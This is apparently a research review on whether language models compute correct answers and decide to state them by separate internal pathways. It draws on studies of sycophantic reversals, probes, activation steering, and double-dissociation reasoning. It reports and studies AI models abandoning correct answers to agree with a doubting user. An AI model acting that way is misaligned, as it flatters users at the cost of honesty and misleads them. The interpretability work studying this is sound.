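# Whether language models find the correct answer and decide whether to state it by separate pathways

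## The hypothesis and the tools used to test it

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to side with the user at the expense of accuracy. It is easiest to measure on questions that have a settled answer. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, give an example in which a user asks whether the T-Rex was nearer in time to the Stegosaurus or to humans. The model correctly answers humans. The user replies, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" The model apologises and switches to the Stegosaurus, although the user has offered no fact or argument. In a companion transcript, identical up to the expression of doubt, the model keeps its answer and adds that about 65 million years separate the T-Rex from humans.

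In a sycophantic reversal, a model that answers a question correctly without pressure switches to a wrong answer after a user offers an opinion or expresses doubt. One possible explanation is the two-pathway hypothesis, which holds that one process finds the correct answer and a separate process, responding to the user rather than the question, decides whether the model states it or defers.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) gives the closest published wording of this hypothesis, under the name "registered-but-overridden". In this account, the model detects the user's error with the same circuitry it uses for any false statement, but later components produce agreement anyway. Pandey contrasts this with "blind agreement", in which the model has learned to please and does not distinguish correct beliefs from incorrect ones. If the model does register the error, a monitor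 could in principle read that signal; otherwise, training has to teach the model to detect such errors.

### Four claims in one

The hypothesis bundles together at least four claims, and it is easy to take evidence for one as evidence for the others.

1. Persistence: while the user is pressing, the model's internal activations still carry the correct answer.
2. Order: the model settles on that answer before deference acts.
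3. Independence: one intervention can change how well the model finds answers without changing how readily it defers, and another can do the reverse.
4. Output only: deference changes what the model states and leaves the answer it found as it was.

Testing persistence requires reading the model's activations during the pressured conversation. To test order, an experimenter needs these readings at each layer to see which process comes first. Independence requires a double dissociation, in which one intervention changes only the first ability and another changes only the second. Genadi and colleagues report something close to this in a small model. The output-only claim is the hardest to establish because the experimenter has to show that deference left something unchanged.

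Independence can hold even if the output-only claim fails. Suppose a component's only role is to feed the user's suggestion into the search for an answer. Switching it off prevents the reversal on questions that come with a suggestion and leaves accuracy unchanged on questions that don't. The experimenter sees deference fall and accuracy hold, which looks like two pathways even though the component caused the wrong answers by corrupting the search, leaving no correct answer for the model to withhold.

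Persistence is also a weaker claim than it sounds. A model might contain a signal that "the capital of Australia is Sydney" is false without representing the correct answer, "Canberra". It might also contain a trace of the correct answer that no later computation uses.

### What "the model knows" usually means

Papers on sycophancy often say that a model "knows" the answer it abandons, usually meaning only that the model answers correctly when nobody is pressing it. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) keeps only the items a model gets right under a neutral prompt, and describes this as common practice. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) infers knowledge from high accuracy on the plain questions. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter filter. On multiple-choice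 questions, the model must also choose the correct answer when the experimenters move it to a different letter, which excludes cases where the model has only memorised the letter.

*Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) relies heavily on this kind of check. Outside the pressured conversation, two models were asked to choose between the true statement and the false one the user had presupposed. Both chose the truth more than 98% of the time. The rate stayed above 95% even for conversations in which the model had given way on the first turn. The paper concludes that the models did not give way out of ignorance.

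A correct answer to a neutral prompt rules out simple ignorance, but it doesn't show what the model computed in the conversation where it gave way to the user's opinion. A language model produces its answer from the whole prompt, including the user's opinion, so the neutral and pressured runs are two different computations.

### Two kinds of pressure and two rates

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, ran both of the standard tests on five AI assistants. In one test, the user responded to the assistant's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. In the other test, of a kind used in earlier studies, the user included a view with the question, such as "I think the answer is [incorrect answer], but I'm really not sure". This reduced accuracy by up to 27%, with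 the largest drop in LLaMA 2.

The first form of pressure is content-free pushback, which names no alternative and leaves the model to find a replacement answer itself. The second is a stated opinion, which gives the model a particular answer as a candidate. Chen and colleagues found that largely different components carry the two, so a result about one need not hold for the other. The distinction can be less clear when a question has only two possible answers, as the dinosaur question does, because doubting one answer comes close to naming the other.

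Researchers also measure sycophancy in two ways. The flip rate is the share of initially correct answers that become wrong under pressure, and the agreement rate is the share of all questions on which the model gives the wrong answer the user named. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 multiple-choice questions right without pressure. The user then names a wrong option for every question, and 20 of the 50 correct answers become wrong, so the flip rate is 40%. If the model ends on the user's option for 18 of the questions it first got right and 30 of those it first got wrong, the agreement rate is 48%. Only 18 of those 48 agreements replaced a correct answer, and the model might have chosen the same option without pressure in some of the other 30. The other 2 flips went to wrong options the user had not named.

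How large an effect looks depends on the denominator. When Genadi and colleagues challenged Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model from Google, 21% of all its answers went from correct to incorrect. Another 31% were correct and stayed correct, so the model abandoned about 40% of its initially correct answers. Wang and colleagues report an average agreement rate of 63.7% across seven models, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. That figure covers every question, including those the models could not answer without pushback. It also includes agreement by chance. A model that ignored the user and got 60 of 100 four-option questions right would still choose the user's randomly named wrong option about 13 times. Content-free pushback has no agreement rate, since the user names no answer to agree with.

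### Where an answer could sit inside a model

Current language models are transformers, which read text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token position, the model keeps a vector, or long list of numbers, called the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of the internal representations of Claude models, describes the stream as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. Llama-3.1-8B, which appears often in this literature, has 32 layers.

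Each layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads copy information from earlier token positions to the current one; they are how the words "are you sure?" can affect the position where the model is about to begin its second answer. MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons) work on one position at a time. They transform what is already there, and much of the recall of facts appears to happen in them. Both kinds add their output to the stream. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, lightly simplified, the stream *h* after layer ℓ is

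*h*(ℓ) = *h*(ℓ − 1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

so at any depth the stream equals the input plus the sum of everything the components have written up to that point. After the last layer, a fixed matrix turns the stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Those scores determine the next word.

This design limits what "separate pathways" could mean. All the components write to one stream, so finding the correct answer and deciding whether to state it cannot each have a stream of their own. The two processes could still use different heads, work at different layers, or write along different directions. A direction is a line in activation space along which a property such as truthfulness varies. Because the stream is a sum, it can contain both the correct answer and the user's wrong one, so detecting one does not rule out the other.

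### What each tool can show

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. Researchers record the activations from many runs, label each run by whether the model flipped or held, and fit a weighted sum of the activations that predicts the label. High accuracy shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues point out that a layer can contain leftovers from earlier processing that nothing downstream uses. A probe can also succeed by detecting something that merely correlates with the property. One safeguard is to train a second probe on random labels and compare its accuracy with that of the real one.

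Tests of persistence are also hard to interpret because the model has already written the correct answer in the transcript before the pushback. A probe that finds "humans" in the activations afterward may be detecting only the model's record of its previous sentence.

A probe can also outperform the model's stated answer without revealing hidden knowledge. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model that answers "yes" to every item and so scores 50%. Yet the gap between the model's output scores for "yes" and "no" separates valid items from invalid ones well (0.887, where 1 is perfect). The information was therefore present in the model's output scores and was lost only in the final choice of word.

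The logit lens needs no training. It decodes the residual stream at an intermediate layer as if that layer were the last, showing which answer scores highest at that depth. On a multiple-choice question, it can track each option's score across the layers, so it is well suited to testing the order claim. Chen and colleagues caution that it shows when an answer has become ready for output but misses information in any other form. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) lists other known faults: the readouts are biased towards certain tokens and unreliable in early layers, and the method fails altogether on some models. A newer variant, the Jacobian lens, corrects for how representations change between layers. It estimates how a small change at one layer would alter the model's later output, on average across many texts.

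*Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) directly tested the persistence claim, and its results show how much the choice of lens matters. Ni and Zou first tried to read the answer itself. To check this readout, they had a coordinator order the model to report a particular letter regardless of its own answer, so that the stated and preferred answers were known to differ. The readout ranked the model's own letter first in none of 1,000 cases. A readout's failure to find the answer is therefore poor evidence that the answer is gone.

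Ni and Zou therefore looked for an unstated premise instead. To name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, a model has to pass through Spain, which nobody in the conversation mentions. Scripted peers then unanimously insisted on a wrong answer such as Rome. Among the models that gave in, the Jacobian lens placed the original premise in its top 100 tokens more often than an unrelated control, by 85 percentage points in Qwen3.5-4B, 22 and 24 points in two other models, and only 3 points in Llama-3.1-8B. With the logit lens, the margin was at most 6 points in the first three models. When Ni and Zou hid the model's earlier answer so that it could not reread it, the premise appeared more often than the control in all four models, by 25 to 43 points. This is good evidence that some of the original reasoning can survive when a model gives in, but the experiment tested a premise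 rather than the answer, and pressure from a group of other agents rather than from a user.

Probes and lenses only observe. To find out whether something has an effect, researchers have to interfere with the model while it runs.

Steering changes the activations *h* to *h* + α*w*, where *w* is a direction and α sets the strength and sign of the change. A common way to obtain *w* is to average the activations over runs that show the behaviour and subtract the average over runs that do not. If a positive α produces more reversals and a negative one fewer, the direction has a causal effect on them. Vennemeyer and colleagues stress that two directions can differ without the model using them independently. To test independence, the experimenter has to steer along each direction and check that the behaviour associated with the other does not change.

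Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another run. In the first run, the prompt contains no opinion and the model answers a question correctly. In the second, the prompt includes an opinion and the model answers wrongly. The experimenter copies the residual stream at layer 12 from the correct run into the matching position in the wrong one, and the model then finishes its answer. If this restores the correct answer, the content of the stream at that point mattered to the reversal. Chen and colleagues score recovery from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Repeating the swap at every layer shows where the difference between the two runs starts to affect the answer.

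Ablation removes a component or a direction, typically by setting it to zero or to its average value. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of these methods, treats the resulting drop in performance as a test of whether the behaviour needs the component. Barez and colleagues warn that if performance does not change, the information may have reached the output by another route, so the result does not show that the component is unused.

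All these tools require access to a model's activations. Most of the internal evidence on sycophancy therefore comes from open-weight models of about 2 to 70 billion parameters, while the evidence on frontier models is mainly behavioural.

### Rival accounts

Some rivals to the two-pathway hypothesis also predict reversals. Chen and colleagues argue that when a user states an opinion, it biases the model's search for an answer, so the model retrieves the wrong one. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that the model treats the user's word as evidence and gives it too much weight. They see this as a fault in the model's otherwise useful tendency to revise its answers based on information in the prompt, whatever the source.

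A simpler possibility is that the model's knowledge was weak to begin with. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) therefore measures how conformity varies with the model's uncertainty. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (Pokharel and Agrawal, 2026) sorts trials by whether the model was right before content-free pressure and whether it then changed its answer. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer in 65% of trials. In 41% of all trials, the answer it changed had been wrong from the start. Counting only initially correct answers excludes those cases but still includes lucky guesses, which are inevitable on a multiple-choice test.

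However, weak knowledge is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the same experiment, 70% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers were correct in English and 60% in Japanese, yet under pressure it abandoned 64% of its correct English answers and only 10% of its correct Japanese ones.

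## Steering truthfulness and resistance to pushback independently

Genadi and colleagues come closest to showing the double dissociation needed to support the independence claim. Steering a small model along one direction changed how often it answered correctly, and steering it along another changed how often it abandoned a correct answer. They took the first direction and much of their method from an earlier study of truthfulness.

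### The truthful direction

A model that writes a falsehood in one context sometimes gives the correct answer in another. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, looked for an internal signal they could use to get a model to give the correct answer. They turned TruthfulQA's 817 questions into 5,918 question-answer pairs, each labeled true or false. They fed the pairs to LLaMA-7B, an open-weight model from Meta, and recorded the output of every attention head at the last token of the answer. Then they trained a separate linear probe on each head to tell true pairs from false ones. The probes on many heads did no better than chance, but the probe on one head in layer 14 classified 83.3% of held-out pairs correctly.

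The model's own written answers were true about 40 percentage points less often than the probe was correct. Li and colleagues treat this difference as a gap between what the model "knows" and what it tells. The comparison somewhat favors the probe, because guessing gets about half the labels right, while written answers have no such baseline.

To narrow the gap, they picked the heads with the most accurate probes and shifted their outputs while the model was writing:

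head output → head output + α σ θ

Here θ is the head's truthful direction, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction, and α, which the experimenter chooses, is the size of the shift in standard deviations. For LLaMA-7B, Li and colleagues chose 48 heads and α = 15, and applied the shift at every token the model generated. They call the technique inference-time intervention.

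The score multiplies how truthful the answers were by how informative they were, so a model could not do well by replying "I have no comment" to everything. The score rose from 32.5% to 65.1% for Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. Setting α too high brought back the "no comment" replies. Multiple-choice accuracy, which depends on the probabilities the model gives to ready-made answers, rose only from 27.8% to 31.9%. The shift seems to have changed what Alpaca wrote much more than how it ranked true answers against false ones.

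This complicates using the truthful direction as a stand-in for the ability to find answers. Li and colleagues offered it as a way to get a model to state what it already knew, which is closer to deciding whether to state an answer than to finding one. Still, the same shift gave LLaMA-7B modest gains on ordinary factual questions, including a rise from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic subjects.

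### A direction for reversals

Genadi and colleagues applied this approach to sycophantic reversals in Gemma-3-4B and in Llama-3.2-3B, a similarly small model from Meta. Each model answered each TruthfulQA question in its own words, the user expressed polite doubt, and the model answered again. The researchers used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, so each prompt produces only one reply. GPT-4o then graded both answers against a list of acceptable ones.

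The grader could mark an answer only as correct or incorrect, so a reply that withdraws the first answer without offering another probably counts as a reversal. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, counted such replies separately and found them in 8.2% of conversations that began with a correct answer for Llama-3.2-1B and 1.4% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. A flip rate may therefore include cases where the model withdrew a correct answer without adopting a wrong one.

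For each layer of the residual stream, each MLP layer and each attention head, Genadi and colleagues trained a logistic-regression probe:

*p*(reversal) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*)))

Here *h* contains the activations at that place in the model, *w* contains the probe's weights, and *b* is a constant. The formula adds *b* to the weighted sum of the activations and converts the total into a probability, so a total of 0 gives 50% and a total of 2 gives about 88%.

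In Gemma, the residual-stream probe reached 99.6% accuracy at layer 15, and the best MLP probe reached 97.3% at around layer 10. Accuracy was already high in the early layers. Only a small group of attention heads in the middle layers had accurate probes, and in Llama the signal was concentrated in even fewer heads.

The weights also supply a direction for steering, because moving *h* along *w* raises the probe's estimate that the model will give way:

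*h*(steered) = *h* + α σ *w* / ‖*w*‖

Dividing *w* by its length, ‖*w*‖, gives a vector of length 1. Genadi and colleagues do not define σ, but their formula has the same form as Li and colleagues' formula, where σ is the standard deviation along the direction. They chose the number of heads and the value of α by trying a grid of combinations.

Steering the heads worked as intended for α between about −10 and 10. Reversals increased with α, while accuracy on the first answer stayed fairly stable. Steering the residual stream or the MLP layers had erratic effects and often damaged the generated text. When Genadi and colleagues steered four MLP layers of Llama at once, first-answer accuracy fell from 51.8% to 41.5%.

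The table gives the main results in percent. One baseline uses random directions to test whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect. The other is a system prompt that tells the model to stay truthful and not to agree with incorrect statements.

| | Gemma: first answer correct | Gemma: second answer correct | Gemma: flip rate | Llama: first answer correct | Llama: second answer correct | Llama: flip rate |
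|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 52.4 | 42.6 | 40.7 | 51.8 | 37.2 | 51.7 |
| System prompt | 62.8 | 48.1 | 40.7 | 58.5 | 48.2 | 37.5 |
| Random direction, heads | 50.0 | 42.7 | 45.1 | 54.2 | 39.0 | 42.7 |
| Random direction, MLP | 54.2 | 45.1 | 42.6 | 51.8 | 42.0 | 44.7 |
| Probe direction, heads | 54.8 | 53.6 | 34.4 | 51.2 | 49.3 | 25.0 |
| Probe direction, MLP | 50.0 | 39.6 | 43.9 | 53.8 | 39.8 | 44.4 |
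| Probe direction, residual stream | 51.8 | 46.9 | 41.2 | 52.4 | 39.0 | 44.2 |

Steering the attention heads halved Llama's flip rate. Steering them in a random direction also lowered it, by nine points, so about a third of the improvement may come simply from disturbing the heads. In Llama's MLP layers and residual stream, steering along the probe directions worked no better than steering along random ones, even though probes could detect the signal there.

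The result for Gemma is much weaker than it looks. Nearly all the percentages in the table correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 164, which suggests that the test set had 164 questions, about a fifth of TruthfulQA. If so, head steering cut Llama's reversals from 44 of 85 initially correct answers to 21 of 84, a difference that chance is very unlikely to produce. It cut Gemma's from 35 of 86 to 31 of 90, a drop of about six percentage points. The standard error on that drop is about seven points if the two runs are treated as independent samples, so chance could easily produce a drop that large.

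Steering raised Gemma's number of correct second answers from 70 to 88. Eight of the 18 extra answers were correct first answers that Gemma now kept, and the other ten were wrong first answers that it now corrected. It corrected 19 of 78 wrong first answers without steering and 29 of 74 with it. If steering only made Gemma more resistant to pushback, it would not produce more corrections and might well produce fewer, so it seems to have improved the second attempt more generally. In Llama, the number of corrections barely changed (20 without steering, 18 with it), and the whole gain came from correct answers that the model kept. Llama's result therefore fits resistance to pushback much better than Gemma's does.

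### Transfer to other questions

Genadi and colleagues next applied the best head-steering settings from TruthfulQA to MMLU and to ARC, a set of school science questions. This is a stricter test, since they had not tuned the settings on these questions.

Steering also lowered flip rates on new questions, but it did not halve them as it had for Llama on TruthfulQA. On MMLU, Gemma's flip rate fell from 52.0% to 44.4%, while neither the system prompt nor a random direction lowered it. On ARC, Gemma's rate barely changed, from 52.4% to 51.5%. Llama's rate fell from 63.9% to 58.8% on MMLU, where the system prompt lowered it slightly more, to 58.3%. On ARC, steering lowered Llama's rate from 53.4% to 46.7%, compared with 49.6% for the system prompt.

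All of these tests used polite doubt. Aamir and Bin Adil found that models differ in which kind of pushback causes the most reversals. "Are you sure?" caused more reversals than an emotional appeal in Qwen2.5-1.5B (49.7% against 37.7%), and fewer in Llama-3.2-1B (37.8% against 52.4%). A direction that reduces reversals under polite doubt may therefore be less effective under other kinds of pressure.

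### Comparing the two directions

In their central comparison, Genadi and colleagues steered Gemma along each direction separately and measured the change from the unsteered model. Steering along the truthful direction raised accuracy on both the first and second answers but barely changed the flip rate. Steering negatively along the sycophancy direction lowered the flip rate and had little effect on accuracy. They report this behavioural comparison only for Gemma.

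A flip rate can stay constant while accuracy rises because it is the share of correct answers that the model abandons. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and abandons 20 of those answers, a flip rate of 40%. If steering helps it get 60 right and it then abandons 24, the flip rate is still 40%. However, a constant rate might hide a change in resistance to pushback. The model could give up the ten newly correct answers more easily, which would mask any greater resistance on the original 50.

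The system prompt had the same effect on Gemma as the truthful direction. It raised first-answer accuracy by ten points but did not change the flip rate, even though it explicitly told the model not to agree with incorrect statements.

Steering along the sycophancy direction may also affect accuracy more than the comparison suggests. Genadi and colleagues repeated the head steering on a different split of TruthfulQA to compare linear probes with more flexible ones. Gemma's first answers, given before the user expressed any doubt, went from 45.1% to 51.2% correct. (The heading over these figures calls them sycophancy rates, but the columns and the discussion make sense only if they are accuracies.) Llama's first-answer accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

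Genadi and colleagues also compared the directions of the probe weights for truthfulness and sycophancy in each head. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. The mean was −0.22, with a spread of 0.12. About a third (32%) of the 32 heads with the most accurate truthfulness probes were also among the 32 with the most accurate sycophancy probes. In a model with a few hundred heads, two random sets of 32 would share far fewer.

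Genadi and colleagues interpret the negative cosine between the sycophancy and truthful directions as evidence that most heads encode "opposing or independent components" of the two behaviours. But the sycophancy direction points towards giving way, and they steered against it to reduce reversals. If the truthful direction points towards true answers, as in the original study, a cosine of −0.22 means that the shift they applied leaned slightly towards truthfulness. Pandey also objects to the comparison, attributing the limited overlap to prompt format, because one direction comes from single questions with answers and the other from longer dialogues.

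In the abstract of the published paper, Genadi and colleagues infer that factual accuracy and resistance to deference "arise from related but distinct mechanisms". In the body, they claim more strongly that "different internal mechanisms" govern the two, and that an experimenter can adjust each behaviour independently while the model runs. The steering results bear directly on the claim about independent adjustment, but the claim about mechanisms needs a further argument.

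### What the implicated heads attend to

An attention head gives each earlier token a weight, which shows how much it draws on that token. Genadi and colleagues compared the 32 heads in Gemma whose probes were most accurate with the 32 whose probes were least accurate. They divided each dialogue into five parts: the question, the first answer, the user's disagreement, the model's conceding phrases (such as "You are absolutely right") and the second answer. Then they averaged the weight each head gave to each part while the model wrote the concession and the second answer.

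The heads with accurate probes attended mostly to the later parts of the dialogue, especially the user's disagreement and the model's concession, while the other heads spread their attention more evenly. Genadi and colleagues suggest that steering works by reducing attention to these passages, so that the model relies more on its original answer.

The intervention adds a fixed vector to a head's output regardless of what the head attends to, and leaves the head's attention weights at that token unchanged. Any change in attention would have to arise later, in deeper layers or as the model writes different words. Attention weights also don't show whether a head passes along the user's doubt or suppresses the model's earlier answer. Genadi and colleagues treat the attention patterns as correlational.

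### Whether the probes read a concession already on the page

It also matters whether the heads were tracking a concession the model had already written. The meaning of the 99.6% accuracy depends heavily on the token at which Genadi and colleagues recorded the activations for their probes, which the paper does not give. A probe that can predict a reversal before the reply begins has detected something like a decision, whereas one that reads the activations after "My apologies" may have detected only the apology.

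Genadi and colleagues' example of a labelled pair suggests that their probes read activations from the model's second reply. The two dinosaur transcripts are identical up to the end of the user's challenge. In these models, the activations at any token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the activations up to that point are identical too, and no probe could tell the pair apart without reading the second reply. If the training data instead contained a single transcript per question, a probe could in principle predict the reversal from the prompt, but 99.6% accuracy would be remarkable for a forecast. The high accuracy in early layers also suggests that the probes detect surface features of the text. Li and colleagues, whose method Genadi and colleagues follow, took their readings at the end of the answer.

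Aamir and Bin Adil tried to predict whether a model would reverse its answer. In two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, they recorded the residual stream at the last token before the second reply. They used four styles of pushback on each question, so the same question could produce a reversal in one conversation and a firm answer in another. This let them compare the recordings from both outcomes while holding the topic constant. They averaged the differences to get a direction and tested it on questions they had left out.

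The measure was the probability that the direction would score a random reversal above a random firm answer, where 0.5 is guessing. The best layer reached 0.58 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.55 in Llama-3.2-1B, and the Llama result was indistinguishable from the result with shuffled labels. The same procedure scored a perfect 1.0 at detecting whether the prompt contained any pushback, so the method itself worked.

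Such a direction can easily appear even when there is no real effect. In an early run of the experiment, which used 52 conversations from 13 questions, the direction scored 0.81 on the conversations used to build it and 0.53 on questions that were not used to build it.

Aamir and Bin Adil's result makes it harder to take the 99.6% figure as evidence of a decision made before the reply. It does not show that the probes of Genadi and colleagues would fail at the same position, because Aamir and Bin Adil tested models smaller than Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, used trivia questions from TriviaQA, and did not test individual attention heads, where they think the signal might still lie.

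The decision may also be incomplete at that point. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) studies models that reason in writing before they answer. It measures the probability of the correct answer relative to the user's wrong one at each sentence boundary, to find which sentence made the model sycophantic. This method allows for the change to happen partway through a reply.

A direction that tracks apologetic wording could still be useful for steering. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) compares several directions built from pairs of replies, one that gives in to pushback and one that holds firm. The most effective direction came from pairs with added wording, such as "You're right, I apologize for the mistake" in one reply and "I disagree" in the other. A model's own words become part of the text it continues from, so steering it towards conceding phrases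 can plausibly change the answer that follows. If this explanation is right, the direction would represent a way of replying that influences the answer, rather than a separate process that withholds an answer the model has already found.

The steered transcripts from Genadi and colleagues are evidence against the simplest version of this worry, that the direction controls only the apology. If it did, the apology should have been the first thing to disappear under steering. But when asked about the dinosaurs, the steered Gemma still replied, "You are absolutely correct to question me! My apologies." It then correctly said that the T-Rex and humans lived closer in time. Four other published examples also keep the opening concession under steering, whatever happens to the answer. When challenged about iron maidens, the unsteered model said people had used them for public punishment in the United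 States, while the steered model called them a nineteenth-century invention and theatrical spectacle.

Steering made at least one answer worse. When asked what colour Greek and Roman statues were when new, the unsteered model retreated to muted earth tones with some brighter areas. The steered model said that most had a whitish, natural surface, which is the misconception the question was written to test for. The example that Genadi and colleagues chose for the main text also involves no pushback. A user asks whether the Stegosaurus lived in the Triassic period, and the model says yes before steering and correctly says the Late Jurassic after it. Because steering corrected a first answer to a leading question, the example could equally well illustrate a gain in accuracy.

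## Whether independent steering shows separate mechanisms

Genadi and colleagues inferred different mechanisms from the separate effects of two steering directions. This style of argument, called a double dissociation, comes from neuropsychology. Psychologists have argued for decades about what it can prove, and most of their objections apply to language models too.

### Double dissociation in patients

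*Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) illustrates the method with two patients who had memory disorders. After surgery on both temporal lobes, HM could repeat six digits in order but could not commit new events to long-term memory. After a severe head injury, KF could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material normally.

The leading theory at the time was that information reaches long-term memory through short-term memory. HM's case was consistent with this, because his surgery could have damaged only the later step. But KF could still learn, even though the theory implied that his poor short-term memory should have prevented it. Support shifted towards theories in which information can reach long-term memory by a separate route.

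A single patient who can do one task but not another is weaker evidence for separate systems, because the failed task may just be harder. For example, a patient with a reading disorder might read common words but not rare ones, which would not show that the brain has a separate system for rare words. A second patient with the opposite pattern makes difficulty a less likely explanation.

However, the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice showed in 1988 that opposite patterns can come from one system, as Davies explains. Naming might survive mild damage but collapse under severe damage, while copying declines steadily. A mildly injured patient could then score 90% on naming and 70% on copying, and a severely injured one 10% and 30%. The first patient does better on naming and the second on copying, although both have damage to the same system and the first scores higher on both tasks. Shallice therefore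 looked for a crossover, in which each patient outperforms the other on one task.

Taken at face value, the Gemma results show this crossover. The model was more accurate when steered along the truthful direction, and it abandoned fewer correct answers when steered against the sycophancy direction. Different amounts of damage to a single system could not produce that pattern if both abilities decline as damage increases, but other arrangements without separate modules could.

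### Networks that dissociate without separate modules

The classic objection comes from computer simulations. Davies describes a neural network that David Plaut used in 1995 to simulate reading words aloud by way of their meaning. Some patients read concrete words better than abstract ones, and at least one reads abstract words better. In Plaut's network, every connection takes part in reading both kinds of word. One set of connections produces a rough first estimate of a word's meaning, and another refines it.

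When Plaut removed 20% of the connections that make the first guess, the network became much worse at abstract words but less so at concrete ones. When he removed 70% of the refining connections, its performance fell more on concrete words. Concrete words have more features of meaning, so the network had developed stronger refinement for them during training.

This network has two parts, and damaging each has a different effect, but neither part is a module for concrete words or for abstract ones. Two directions in a language model could likewise affect accuracy and reversals differently without one belonging to a process that finds answers and the other to a process that withholds them.

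Changing one quantity can reverse which kind of item a network handles better. Christopher Kello and colleagues, whose work Davies also reviews, trained a network on regular items and exceptions, then varied a number that multiplies the input to its hidden units. The network handled new items better than exceptions when the multiplier was low, and exceptions better when it was high.

Random damage can also produce a double dissociation, though rarely. Plunkett and Bandelow made 13,720 damaged copies of a network that forms plurals and past tenses, removing a random 1% of the connections each time. By their strictest criterion, 126 copies kept regular verbs and lost irregular ones, while one copy did the reverse. Davies puts the resulting probability of a double dissociation at about 1.3 in a million. Researchers are much more likely to find such an unusual combination by steering than by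 random damage, because they fit the steering directions to data, try many heads and strengths, and keep the settings that work best.

Two tasks can also dissociate when they share nearly all their mechanisms. Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn From Double Dissociations?*, imagines inferring the structure of the digestive system from allergies. One person can eat peanuts but not prawns, and another can eat prawns but not peanuts. A small chemical difference, probably late in digestion, is enough to explain this pattern, so it doesn't show that people digest the two foods with separate systems.

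Davies accepts that no rule of logic leads from a double dissociation to separate modules. He treats it as ordinary evidence, whose weight depends on how well each competing theory predicts it. In Bayes' theorem, with D for the double dissociation, T₂ for the theory with two modules and T₁ for the theory with one:

P(T₂ | D) / P(T₁ | D) = [P(D | T₂) / P(D | T₁)] × [P(T₂) / P(T₁)]

The last ratio gives the odds of T₂ against T₁ before the experiment, and the left side gives the odds afterwards. If both theories predict the result equally well, the middle ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. Gemma's response to steering therefore doesn't favor either theory of sycophancy if a model that makes a single decision would be as likely to respond that way as one with separate mechanisms.

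### One decision with two inputs

The following example is an illustration made for this text, and its numbers do not come from any experiment. Suppose that each question has one score, and that the model answers correctly if the score exceeds 0. The share of questions with a score above *x* is

0.5 × e^(−*x*/4), for *x* ≥ −1

Pressure from the user subtracts 2 from the score. This model makes one comparison with 0, and both the support for the correct answer and the user's doubt affect the result. It has no separate steps for choosing an answer and deciding whether to state it.

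Without pressure, the model gets 50% of questions right. Under pressure, it gets a question right only if the original score was above 2. About 30% of all questions (0.5 × e^(−0.5)) meet that condition, so the model has abandoned 39% of its correct answers. The table shows the results of two interventions.

| | First answer correct | Still correct under pressure | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 50% | 30% | 39% |
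| Add 1 to every score | 64% | 39% | 39% |
| Halve the pressure | 50% | 39% | 22% |

Adding 1 to every score raises accuracy without changing the flip rate, while halving the pressure lowers the flip rate without changing accuracy. This is a double dissociation with Shallice's crossover, even though the model has only one stage. The two interventions differ only in the first answers. Under pressure, their results are identical because in both cases the model keeps exactly those answers whose original score was above 1.

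The flip rate stays at exactly 39% because an exponential curve falls by the same proportion over any two intervals of equal length. With another curve, the match would be less exact. If the scores were spread evenly between −5 and 5, adding 1 to every score would raise accuracy from 50% to 60% and lower the flip rate from 40% to 33%. But an experiment as small as the one on Gemma could easily miss a seven-point drop. The result also depends on the measure used. In the exponential example, adding 1 to every score leaves the flip rate unchanged but raises reversals from 20% to 25% of all questions.

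An intervention can lower the flip rate without acting on the pressure. Doubling every score leaves accuracy at 50%, because no score changes sign, but cuts the flip rate to 22%, because any original score above 1 is now above 2 and the answer no longer flips. A direction that made a model more confident in whatever answer it already favoured would therefore produce the same flip rate and accuracy as one that made it less responsive to the user. An experimenter could tell the two apart by steering on questions without pushback and checking whether the favoured answer gains probability.

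In *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, Dunn and Kirsner (1988) proposed reversed association, a stricter test than double dissociation. It requires two measures that rise together between some conditions and move in opposite directions between others. A single quantity cannot produce this pattern if each measure only rises or only falls as that quantity increases.

The one-score model also passes this test. Applying both interventions together raises accuracy from 50% to 64% and the share of correct answers that survive pressure from 61% to 78%. Switching from the added point to the halved pressure lowers accuracy from 64% to 50% but raises survival from 61% to 78%. The test correctly detects two inputs, but it cannot show whether they affect a single decision or act at separate stages.

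### Factual and opinion sycophancy in two models

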